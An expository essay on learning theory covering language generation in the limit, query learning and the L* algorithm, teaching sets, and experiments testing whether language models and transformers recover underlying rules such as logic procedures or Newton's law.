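Gold's learner has to identify the whole language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce new sentences. They assume every candidate language is infinite, so new sentences never run out. After each sentence from the teacher, the learner outputs a string, again without feedback. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a sentence of the target language that the teacher has not yet presented. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable class, meaning any class whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Countable classes include many that no learner can identify.

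For example, suppose each language is a set of evenly spaced integers that either runs upwards from some starting point or extends in both directions. No learner can identify the target, because whenever it settles on a starting point, the teacher can present a number below it. But a learner that has seen 7 and 10 can infer that the spacing divides 3, so it can safely output 13, 16, 19 and so on.

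Those outputs are safe because every language that fits the examples contains them. Sometimes no new output is safe. For instance, if each language may also include any finite set of stray numbers, every example so far might be a stray. The learner then has to guess numbers that may be wrong, yet eventually stop making mistakes.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works down the numbered list of languages. A language is critical if it contains every sentence the teacher has presented so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each critical language is therefore a subset of the critical ones before it. At step t, the algorithm finds the last critical language among the first t and outputs a sentence from it that the teacher has not presented.

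Suppose the list starts with all positive whole numbers, followed by the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. The target is the even numbers. A learner that always guessed the first language that fit the examples would stay with the whole numbers forever and might keep producing odd ones. After the teacher presents 8, 16 and 24, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner uses the third language and outputs 4, which is valid. If the teacher presents 6 next, the multiples of 4 and of 8 no longer fit, so the learner goes back to the even numbers and outputs 2.

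The general proof has the same structure. Any language ahead of the target on the list that lacks one of the target's sentences drops out once the teacher presents such a sentence. Every earlier language that still fits then contains the whole target, so the target is critical from then on. Once the learner looks far enough down the list to include the target, the last critical language is either the target or a subset of it. Every output is therefore valid, even though the learner never finds out which critical language is the target.

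When the list is finite, a fixed number of different examples is enough for generation. Let m be the largest number of sentences shared by any group of languages on the list that have only finitely many sentences in common. After m + 1 different sentences, the languages that still fit must share infinitely many sentences, and a generator can safely output any of those shared sentences. No fixed number of examples is always enough for identification, even with two candidates, such as the language of all strings and the language of even-length strings. For that pair, a generator can output even-length strings without seeing any examples.

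If a user chooses how the output must begin, there is no longer a fixed number of examples that is always enough. In another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, two languages share all the strings that begin with a, but strings that begin with b must have odd length in one language and even length in the other. A learner that has seen only strings beginning with a can't tell how to complete one that begins with b, however many examples it has seen.

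For an infinite list, the theorem does not limit the number of invalid strings the learner may output first. It shows that generation can be possible where identification is not, but it guarantees nothing about a system trained on any finite amount of text.

### Validity and breadth

The algorithm can also end up generating from only a very small part of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination in language models, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces too small a range of outputs. They asked whether every method that eventually stops making mistakes must give up breadth. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English generator that produces only sentences that call it good, each with one more "very" than the last. These sentences are all valid, but they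 leave out nearly all of English.

To measure breadth, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put the sentences of the target K in a fixed order, for instance by importance. Let D be the set of sentences that the generator produces before the teacher presents them, and K[n] the first n sentences of K. The lower density of the generator is

lim inf |D ∩ K[n]| / n, as n → ∞,

which is the largest fraction that its coverage of the first n sentences eventually stays above or arbitrarily close to. The original algorithm has lower density zero on some classes, as *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes. In 2025 Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that guarantees 1/8 for every countable class, and they later raised this to 1/2.

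No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2. Even if the generator knows the target, the teacher can keep presenting the first sentence that neither of them has used, and so claim about half of the language. By this measure, a generator that doesn't know the language can do as well in the long run as one that does. The limit is 1/2 because the generator produces only one string for each of the teacher's. If it produced nine each time, the limit would be 9/10.

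Cai and colleagues reached a density of 1/2 with a simpler method. The original algorithm loses density when it moves to a language that is too small and the teacher then presents a sentence outside it. Their version looks further down the list only after its current guess has held for an exponentially growing number of steps, so the number of such losses among the first n sentences grows only logarithmically with n. They also proved that a randomized generator can achieve 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the teacher fixes the order of the sentences in advance.

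A generator with a lower density of 1/2 may still cover whole topics or styles poorly. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. When the sentences lie along a single line, a region is a run of consecutive sentences. The best coverage a generator can guarantee in this case depends on the class and the target, and can take any value from 0 to 1/2.

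Angluin's telltales help explain which targets allow the full 1/2. Languages can be removed from the class in rounds, starting with every language that has a telltale, then every language that has one relative to those that remain, and so on. Kleinberg and Wei's results guarantee 1/2 for any target removed after finitely many rounds. In the class of sets that contain all the whole numbers or all but one, the full set is removed in the second round. A learner that can't identify the target in this class can still cover every large region as well as one that is given the target.

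When sentences are points on a line, one generator can achieve the best possible coverage for every target in the class. This is not always possible in two or more dimensions, as when a language model represents text by lists of numbers. Regions in these spaces are boxes, and Kleinberg and Wei exclude boxes that contain very few sentences for their size, because even a generator that knows the target can fail on them. They constructed classes in which the best coverage for one target requires worse coverage for another, so the designer has to choose which possible languages matter most.

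## A teacher who answers questions or picks the examples

Gold's learner had to take sentences in whatever order the teacher presented them, and a PAC learner has to take whatever examples are drawn from the data distribution. A learner may need far fewer examples if it can choose which inputs to ask about, or if a teacher who knows the target rule picks helpful examples.

In one example, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024, and the hypothesis class has 1,024 cut-offs, each of which labels the numbers at or above it positive. If the target is 700, a learner can be certain of it only after seeing that 699 is negative and 700 is positive. With uniform random examples, the learner needs 512 draws on average to see either number and another 1,024 to see the other, or 1,536 in all. For a 99% chance of seeing both, it needs about 5,400 draws.

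A learner that may ask for the label of any number needs ten questions. It first asks about 512, and the negative answer puts the cut-off between 513 and 1,024. It then asks about 768, which is positive, so the cut-off is between 513 and 768. Each answer halves the number of candidates, and after the tenth only 700 is left. No strategy can guarantee success with nine questions, because nine yes/no answers have only 512 possible combinations. A helpful teacher needs two examples, 699 and 700. With about a million possible cut-offs, the learner would need 20 questions or an average of 1.6 million random examples, while the teacher would still need only two examples.

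A learner that can ask questions also needs fewer labels when the cut-off can be any real number. The simple learner in the first section needed 461 labelled examples for an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence. If unlabelled inputs are easy to get, it can draw 461 of them, sort them, and find where the labels change by asking for about nine labels. It ends with the same guess and the same guarantee. It still can't identify the exact cut-off, however many questions it asks.

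### Membership and equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner names an input and the teacher gives its label. An imitator makes this kind of query when it asks its demonstrator what to do in a given situation. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule, and the teacher either confirms that it is the target or returns a counterexample, an input that the proposed rule mislabels. The teacher may return any counterexample, so the learner's method has to work even with the least helpful one. Angluin also requires the learner to stop and give one exactly correct answer, whereas Gold's learner could keep revising forever.

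Her example is a learner that must work out when one poker hand beats another. A membership query might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. An equivalence query might propose that the first hand wins when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher could reject this rule with the same two hands, since the pair of twos fits it but loses, or with a queen-high hand that beats a jack-high hand when neither has a pair.

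A learner can tell the at-least rule from the greater-than rule with one membership query about an equal pair. With random examples, it needed 20 billion to have a 99% chance of doing so.

Equivalence queries work well for the AND-rules over 20 yes/no variables. The learner first proposes the AND of all 40 possible conditions, which labels every input negative because some conditions contradict each other. Each counterexample is a positive input that the current proposal labels negative, and the learner deletes every condition that input violates. It never deletes a condition in the target rule, because positive inputs satisfy all of them. The first counterexample removes 20 conditions and each later one removes at least one, so the learner needs at most 22 queries to find the target among 3.5 billion rules. If the teacher rejected wrong proposals without giving counterexamples, Angluin's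 lower bound shows that the learner could need 1,048,575 queries, even if it could also make membership queries.

### The L* algorithm

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the next symbol determine the state it moves to. If it ends in an accepting state, the string belongs to its language. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. Gold had shown that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, but in 1987 Angluin gave an algorithm, L*, that recovers any regular language exactly from membership and equivalence queries.

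The algorithm keeps a list of strings, each standing for one state of the automaton, and a list of endings. For every string and ending, it queries the teacher on whether the string followed by the ending is in the language. If two strings get different answers for the same ending, they must lead to different states, because strings that lead to the same state get the same answer for every ending.

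The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* works through an example with the alphabet {a, b}. A string is in the target language if its number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The smallest automaton for this language has four states, one for each remainder.

1. The learner begins with only the empty string on each list. It asks about the empty string, "a" and "b", and none is in the language. It therefore proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "bbb".
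2. The proposed automaton treats "b" like the empty string. But "b" followed by "bb" is in the language, and "bb" alone is not. The learner adds "b" to its states and "bb" to its endings. With these endings "bb" still looks like the empty string, so the learner proposes an automaton with two states that alternates between them at each b. Both states reject, and the teacher can return "bbb" again.
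3. This time the mistake is to treat "bb" like the empty string, since adding one more b gives a string in the language in the first case and not in the second. The learner adds "bb" to its states and "b" to its endings. When it fills in the missing answers, "bbb" matches none of the three existing states, so it becomes a fourth.
4. The string "bbbb" gets the same answers as the empty string. The learner now has somewhere to go from every state, and its third proposal is correct.

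These are its final answers about each state.

| State | No ending | Ending b | Ending bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

A learner that remembers earlier answers needs 18 membership queries and 3 equivalence queries for this run.

Let m be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language, k the number of symbols in the alphabet, and n the length of the longest counterexample. The learner can never list more than m states, because the answers show that all of its states are really different. Every counterexample adds at least one state, so the learner makes at most m equivalence queries. It also makes at most m²(1 + k) membership queries to fill in its answers and about m·log₂ n to find where its proposals went wrong, using the halving method from the cut-off problem. For an automaton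 with 100 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, this is at most 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries.

L* needs both kinds of query. Infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of membership answers, according to a University of Warsaw lecture, so a learner with only membership queries could never be sure which one is correct. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in principle, because the learner could propose every automaton in turn, but this could take far too long. Angluin called a teacher who answers both kinds "minimally adequate". Engineers and security researchers use such learners to build models of software from its behaviour. According to Vaandrager's *Model Learning* (2017), the most efficient learners then in use all followed Angluin's approach.

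### When questions do not help

Suppose each rule in the class labels exactly one string of d bits positive. A membership query about any other string gets the answer no, which rules out only that string. In the worst case the learner needs 2^d − 1 queries, or 4,294,967,295 for 32 bits. *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning* (Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande, 2026) notes that even a randomized learner that only has to succeed two-thirds of the time needs a number of queries proportional to 2^d.

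The parity rules over 64 bits are at the other extreme. The learner asks about each string that contains a single 1, and the answer is yes exactly when that bit belongs to the rule, so 64 questions identify one rule out of 2^64. But 71 random examples are enough with 99% confidence, so asking questions barely reduces the number of examples needed. Questions help most when the learner can find an input that separates any two rules, but random examples rarely include one.

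Choosing questions at random can still greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Arunachalam and colleagues construct a class whose inputs fall into q² blocks. Every input is negative except in one unknown block, where at least a quarter are positive. With q = 10, a learner can ask about four random inputs in each of the 100 blocks, then use 100 more questions to identify the rule in the block where it found a positive. These 500 questions give it a better than two-thirds chance of success. A deterministic learner needs 10,000. For any 99 inputs it asks about in one block, some rule with its positives in that block makes all 99 negative, so the learner can't eliminate the block.

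One counterexample can solve the single-string problem. If the learner proposes that every string is negative, the only possible counterexample is the string it is looking for. That proposal is not in the class, though, and if the learner has to propose rules from the class, an unhelpful teacher can answer each guess with the guessed string itself. The learner then again needs 2^d − 1 queries.

Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, removed the teacher's freedom to do this by making the teacher draw counterexamples at random from a known distribution. For any finite class of n rules, their algorithm needs at most log₂ n proposals on average, even though every proposal must come from the class. In the single-string problem, a wrong guess and the target disagree on only two strings, so if both are equally likely, the counterexample reveals the target half the time.

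### Random tests instead of equivalence queries

A human expert can often label a case but can rarely confirm that a whole rule is correct. Angluin therefore considers a learner that tests each proposal on random labelled examples from D. If the proposal gets one wrong, that example is the counterexample. If it gets them all right, the learner stops and returns it. For its i-th proposal, the learner needs

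q_i = (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)/ε

examples, rounded up. A proposal with error rate above ε passes this many tests with probability at most e^(−ε·q_i), which is δ/2^i. The sum of δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on is δ, so the chance that the learner ever accepts a bad proposal is at most δ. The number of tests has to increase with i because every new proposal is another opportunity to accept a bad one.

With ε = δ = 0.01, the three equivalence queries in the automaton example become at most 530, 600 and 669 random tests. Passing these tests gives the learner only a PAC guarantee, not proof that the rule is exactly right. For example, suppose the target is the at-least rule for 32-bit numbers and the learner first proposes the greater-than rule. The two rules differ only on equal pairs, and 530 uniformly random tests have about a one in eight million chance of including one.

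Membership queries are still useful after this change. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn finite automata from random examples alone. L* with random tests can, because the learner also asks about strings it chooses.

A PAC learner cannot always be turned into an efficient exact learner. For the single-string rules over 32 bits, the counting bound from the first section shows that 2,679 random examples are enough for a 1% error rate with 99% confidence. But exact recovery could take more than 4 billion equivalence queries if every proposal must come from the class.

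Membership queries have their own practical difficulty, because the learner has to construct the input. Angluin gives the example of a system that learns to recognise tumours. It may identify a feature to ask about but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray that shows it.

### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a target rule is a set of labelled examples that no other rule in the hypothesis class fits. The teaching dimension of the target is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any rule in it. The class of 1,024 cut-offs has teaching dimension 2.

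The AND-rule "variable 3 is yes and variable 8 is no" has a teaching set of four examples. The teacher shows two positive inputs that give opposite values to the other 18 variables, which proves that none of those variables matters. Two negative inputs, each violating only one condition, prove that both conditions are necessary. Recovering the same rule from random examples with 99% confidence took 213 draws. No AND-rule over 20 variables needs more than 21 examples from a teacher.

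The answers to a learner's membership queries form a teaching set once they leave only one candidate. A learner therefore cannot guarantee exact recovery with fewer membership queries than the teaching dimension, and it may need many more. In the single-string problem, one positive example teaches any of the rules, while a learner without a teacher may have to ask about nearly every string. Adding the rule that labels every string negative raises the teaching dimension of the class from 1 to 2^d, even though the other rules are as easy to teach as before. The new rule's only teaching set contains all 2^d strings, because any string left out could be the positive one.

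A learner can avoid this if it assumes the teacher is helpful. If the first example is negative, the learner can conclude that every string is negative, because a helpful teacher would have shown the positive string if there were one. Gold's learner could not draw this conclusion, because its teacher did not have to be helpful.

A teaching set works for every learner that returns a rule from the class consistent with the examples. A teacher who knows more about the learner may be able to use other examples. If the target cut-off is 700, one positive example at 700 is enough for a learner that always guesses the smallest positive number it has seen. A learner that guesses the midpoint between the negative and positive examples succeeds with 649 as a negative example and 750 as a positive one, because it places its cut-off at 699.5. The first learner would guess 750 from those two examples.

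György and colleagues' result that 2d + 2 examples are enough applies to one particular learner, the maximum-margin classifier. Its boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. The proof pairs positive and negative examples from these nearest examples and takes the difference between the two inputs in each pair. The direction of the boundary is a weighted sum of these differences, with no negative weights. Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in geometry, implies that d + 1 of the differences are enough to produce the same sum. Each difference uses two examples, so at most 2d + 2 are needed.

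The teacher has to choose the right few examples from the exponentially many that can lie at the margin. György and colleagues expect a multilayer perceptron trained on the same set to do very poorly, because its symmetries leave it too many other ways to fit so little data. They add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and that finding the smallest set for such a learner may not be feasible. Teaching a language model is harder still, because the model also has to learn ordinary language and the teacher can control only part of its training data.

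### Valiant's original model

The learner in Valiant's 1984 paper used random positive examples and membership queries. Hanneke and colleagues give the exact requirements. The examples come from a distribution over the target's positive inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule that never labels a negative input positive and that misses at most a fraction ε of the positive distribution. For inputs of d bits, the number of examples and queries must be at most polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. Without this limit the model would be trivial, because the learner could ask about all 2^d inputs.

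Valiant argued that it can be natural to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants without one for everything that is not an elephant. A ban on false positives also makes sense when they do much more harm than false negatives. The cut-off learner that guesses the smallest positive example already satisfies the ban without using negative examples.

Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time and to return a rule from the class. Hanneke and colleagues drop both requirements and characterize which classes are then learnable. A class is learnable in this relaxed model if and only if the following condition holds for every set S of inputs that some rule in the class labels entirely positive. There must be a series of membership queries, with length at most polynomial in d, after which every rule that fits the answers labels all of S positive. Each query may depend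 on the earlier answers. For cut-offs one query is enough, because if the smallest number in S is positive, the others must be too.

The learner that uses this result collects positive examples, asks the queries that certify them, and labels an input positive only if every remaining rule does. The target is one of the remaining rules, so there are no false positives. To bound the inputs it misses, the proof counts the possible outputs. A series of at most q queries about d-bit strings, with their answers, can lead to at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) different final rules. The counting argument for finite classes then shows that the learned rule is probably approximately correct once the number of examples is at least

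((d + 1)(q + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The previous section's class of a full set and all the sets with one member missing is PAC learnable but fails this test. For d-bit strings, the class contains the rule that labels every string positive and all the rules that label exactly one string negative. Its VC dimension is 1, and a PAC learner needs only 461 examples for ε = δ = 0.01. But if S contains all the strings, certifying it takes 2^d queries, because any string the learner hasn't asked about could be the missing one.

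With 32-bit strings, a learner in Valiant's model could receive a million positive examples from a uniform distribution and ask a million questions, and any of more than 4 billion strings could still be the exception. The learner has to label nearly all of those 4 billion positive to cover 99% of the positive strings. If the exception is a random string, the learner has about a 99% chance of labelling it positive. Valiant's model does not allow that mistake, although the PAC guarantee would, since it affects only one string in 4 billion.

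Membership queries usually make learning more efficient without changing which classes are learnable. Hanneke and colleagues show that in Valiant's model they can also change which classes are learnable. Their example is linear classifiers in the plane, where the positive inputs are all the points on one side of a straight line. If all the positive examples lie on a circle, a line can separate any one point of the circle from any finite set of the others. Without queries, the learner can therefore be sure only that points in the polygon whose corners are the examples are positive. The polygon meets the circle only at those corners, so the learner misses essentially all future positive inputs.

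With queries, the learner can certify a larger region. At each corner of the polygon, it extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to form a triangle around all the examples. At least one of these triangles lies entirely on the positive side of the target line. The learner asks about the three corners of each triangle and returns the first triangle whose corners are all positive. Everything inside that triangle must be positive, because a straight line cannot have all three corners on one side and part of the triangle on the other. Triangles have a small VC dimension, so a triangle that contains all the examples is likely to contain most future positive inputs.

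The method extends to any number of dimensions, but the learner must ask about points outside its examples. If all inputs are bit strings, linear classifiers are not learnable in Valiant's model. These classifiers include the rule that labels every string positive and all the rules that make exactly one string negative, so the learner again has no efficient way to find the exception.

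## Language models that predict well without recovering the rule

The algorithms in the previous section come with proofs about which targets they recover. A trained neural network does not, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has learned. When they choose the target rule themselves, they can measure how often the model labels new inputs correctly and test separately whether it has recovered the rule.

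### Forty-eight hidden rules

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ran such an experiment in *Beyond Prediction* using in-context learning, in which a language model sees labelled examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. Each example was an item with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a label, HELP (positive) or HURT (negative). A hidden rule determined the label from at most four of the attributes. An AND-rule required all of its conditions to hold, such as attribute 1 being at least medium and attribute 5 being at most medium. An OR-rule required only one of its conditions, and a threshold rule required two conditions out of three or three out of four. There were 16 rules of each kind.

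For each rule, a model received 100 or 200 examples, half of them positive. It then had to label 32 new items and, as a separate task, write down the rule. Half of the new items were positive, so guessing would score 50%. The prompt for writing down the rule gave the kind of rule but not the number of attributes that mattered.

A wrong rule counts against the model only if the examples leave a single rule possible. To check this, Liu, Wan and Liu computed the version space, the set of rules consistent with the examples, among all rules of the right kind with any number of attributes. They counted two rules as the same if both gave every item the same label. For threshold rules with four conditions, a median of 41,537 wrong rules were left after 5 examples, 660 after 12 and 4 after 30. Only the target was left in 47 of the 48 cases after 100 examples, and in all 48 after 200. Labelling the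 new items took even fewer examples. After 100, the remaining rules agreed on the label of all but one of 1,536 items. A program that only crossed out rules inconsistent with the examples would therefore have scored almost 100% both at finding the rule and at labelling new items.

The four language models were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. The ranges below give the lowest and highest scores among them.

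| Kind of rule | Accuracy of predictions | Accuracy of stated rules | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83% | 52–63% | 0–6% |
| OR | 69–80% | 50–51% | 0% |
| Threshold | 67–73% | 51–53% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B recovered 6% of the AND-rules, and no other combination of model and kind of rule recovered any. No model listed exactly the right attributes. On average they listed between 6.6 and 7.5, nearly all of them, which helps explain why the stated rules did little better than guessing. An AND-rule that allows two of the three levels for each of seven attributes labels only (2/3)^7 of all items positive, or about 6%. An OR-rule that accepts one level of each attribute labels only about 6% negative. Both rules give nearly every item the same label, so they score about 50% on a balanced test.

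The models did not make their predictions using the rules they wrote down. Those rules gave the wrong label for 32–39% of the items that the models had predicted correctly. A stated rule is therefore poor evidence of what a model computes, and a model might use the right rule without being able to describe it. The prediction scores are evidence against that possibility here, because a model that applied the right rule without mistakes would have scored 100%.

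These scores are also weak by PAC standards, because the average error rate was 17% or more, compared with 1% in the earlier examples, even though the prompt contained enough information to avoid all errors. The experiment shows that a model can do much better than chance without being able to state the rule, but it is weaker evidence about models that predict almost perfectly. The closest case to near-perfect prediction is a test on a standard mushroom data set, where Qwen2.5-72B predicted 96% of labels correctly and its stated rules scored 67%. That data set has no official target rule, so nobody can say how close the stated rules were to the truth.

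Liu, Wan and Liu also gave the models hints. Naming the relevant attributes raised recovery of AND-rules to between 19% and 84%, depending on the model, but left OR-rules and threshold rules at zero. For OR-rules, a hint that also listed each attribute's allowed levels gave away the whole answer, and Mistral-Small-24B restated it correctly every time. When the hint included one wrong level for each attribute, the model's score fell to 16%, although the examples contradicted the wrong levels. The model seems to have mostly copied the hint without checking it against the examples.

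All four models date from 2024 or January 2025. Asking them to reason before answering, or to criticise and correct their first attempt, did not consistently help. But the prompt asked for only a few sentences of reasoning. Models available in late 2026 can reason at much greater length or write a program to eliminate rules, so these results are a poor guide to how the best of them would do.

### Training a model to state the rule

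Even a small model can learn both to predict labels and to recover the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the largest model they tested, on 3,000 threshold rules. Training on both tasks raised the share of labels it predicted correctly from 64% to 98%, and the share of rules it recovered from zero to 97%. The test rules used combinations of attributes that had not appeared in training. The model did about as well on AND-rules and OR-rules, although its training had included neither.

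A second version was trained only to write down rules. It recovered 96% of them, but its prediction accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The training may simply have damaged its ability to answer in the prediction format. Still, a model can evidently state the right rule and fail to apply it, while the larger models predicted fairly well despite stating the wrong rule.

Fine-tuning in effect taught the model a hypothesis class. Its 97% success rate is an average over rules from the same generator as the training rules, so it has the same limits as a PAC guarantee.

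### Shortcuts in logic problems

A model can also predict well by relying on a statistical shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

Zhang and colleagues used very simple problems. Each one gave some facts, such as that Alice is kind and Alice is calm, and some rules, such as "if kind and calm, then brave". The model had to answer whether a further statement, such as that Alice is brave, followed from them. A procedure called forward chaining solves all such problems. It finds a rule whose conditions are all known facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats. The depth of a problem is the number of steps it needs, which here was at most six. Zhang and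 colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step. This version got every answer right, so the network could represent the target rule.

They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems from two generators. The rules-first generator picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answer. The answers-first generator decided which statements were true and then picked facts and rules to match. Either generator could produce any problem of this type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

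| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

PAC theory allows this result, because its guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the training data. At depth six, the first network gets 4.5% of problems from the rules-first generator wrong and 42.7% of those from the answers-first one. A network trained on a mixture of the two scored at least 95.6% on new problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% at depth six after a small change to the answers-first generator.

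One shortcut was the number of rules in the problem. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so the answer is more often "yes" when there are many rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. To see whether BERT relied on this, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems and kept a selection in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On these balanced problems, the original network's accuracy at depth six fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% at depth six on the answers-first test, instead of 57.3%.

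Removing one shortcut therefore helped, but most of the gap remained. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer, and combinations of features predict it better. In the rules-first data, 91% of problems with 15 facts had the answer "yes". Among those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length, 99% did. Balancing the answers for that one combination would require generating at least 55 times as many problems, and there are many other combinations.

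Some shortcuts are unavoidable, such as the greater-than rule when the sample contains no equal pairs, because nothing in the data contradicts them. BERT, however, made some mistakes even on new problems from its training distribution, so that distribution included problems that contradicted what it had learned. Keeping the right weights can also be difficult. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, who started with a transformer that already solved such problems exactly and found that further training could destroy that solution.

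### Writing out the steps

BERT had to answer without writing out any steps first. In 2025 György and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer type of transformer, which produces text one word at a time. They trained two versions on rules-first problems only, one to answer directly and the other to write out each step of forward chaining before answering. The version that wrote out its steps was much more accurate, scoring 1.0 on new rules-first problems and 0.999 on answers-first ones.

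This is probably because each written step is a much easier rule to learn. The network only has to find a rule whose conditions are already among the facts and copy out its conclusion, and counting the rules doesn't help it do that. The problems were also smaller than Zhang's, with at most 40 rules instead of 120, but this difference can't explain why one version did better than the other.

György and colleagues point out that the result is still not exact. They tested the network on 2,048 problems, so an accuracy of 0.999 means about two mistakes. Even the perfect score does not prove exact recovery, since a network with an error rate of 0.1% would achieve it 13% of the time. The experiment shows that training on the steps can greatly reduce the harm from this distribution shift. It does not show what would happen with longer problems or problems designed to make the network fail.

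### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns this law.

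Researchers trained a neural network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the positions. Since planets move little between observations, repeating the last position also predicts the next one quite well, but the average squared error of that method was about 6,000 times as large as the network's.

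To find out whether the network had also learned about gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. A network that already represented force internally should have needed few examples, but this network's predictions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's force predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

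A light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same orbit, so the orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass. Without that mass, no learner could work out the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance still varied. They also ran the formula search on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the most similar training cases. The search found Newton's law for this method in all five samples.

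They gave a smaller version of the test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun and gave the size of the force at ten of them, without labelling those numbers as forces. Each model had to fill in the other 440 values. Within one solar system, the force is a constant divided by the squared distance from the sun, so one value is enough to calculate the rest. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, but most of their answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and one way of asking the question. It shows that the models often failed to recognise where the law applied, but they might still have been able to use it if the prompt had mentioned force.

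The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues involves a stricter standard than exact recovery, because it tests whether the network has learned something that would help with related tasks. For one planet and one sun, continuing an ellipse at the right speed gives the same future positions as applying Newton's law. A network that continued the ellipse perfectly would agree with the target on every input, so further orbits could not show which method it used. The difference matters only when the task changes, for instance to predicting a force or the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

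Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to predict the next move chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When they trained such a network further to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the information that its original task required, and that information also helped with another task. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time about which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for one that had not.

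### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up over a long prediction.

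They then varied how many past positions the network could use and tested what it represented with linear probes, which try to estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two past positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

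A standard approximation suggests why. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, a(t) its acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt².

A network given only the last two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, but it must also compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. This made the problem easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set, where the masses varied.

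The networks that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately because using many past positions made them less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two designs by their error rate on orbits would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less well. The force-based network was only a partial success. A probe can show that a quantity is present in a network, but not that the network would use it on a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that the network never produces Newton's equations, and that a researcher has to know which quantity to look for before a probe can find it.

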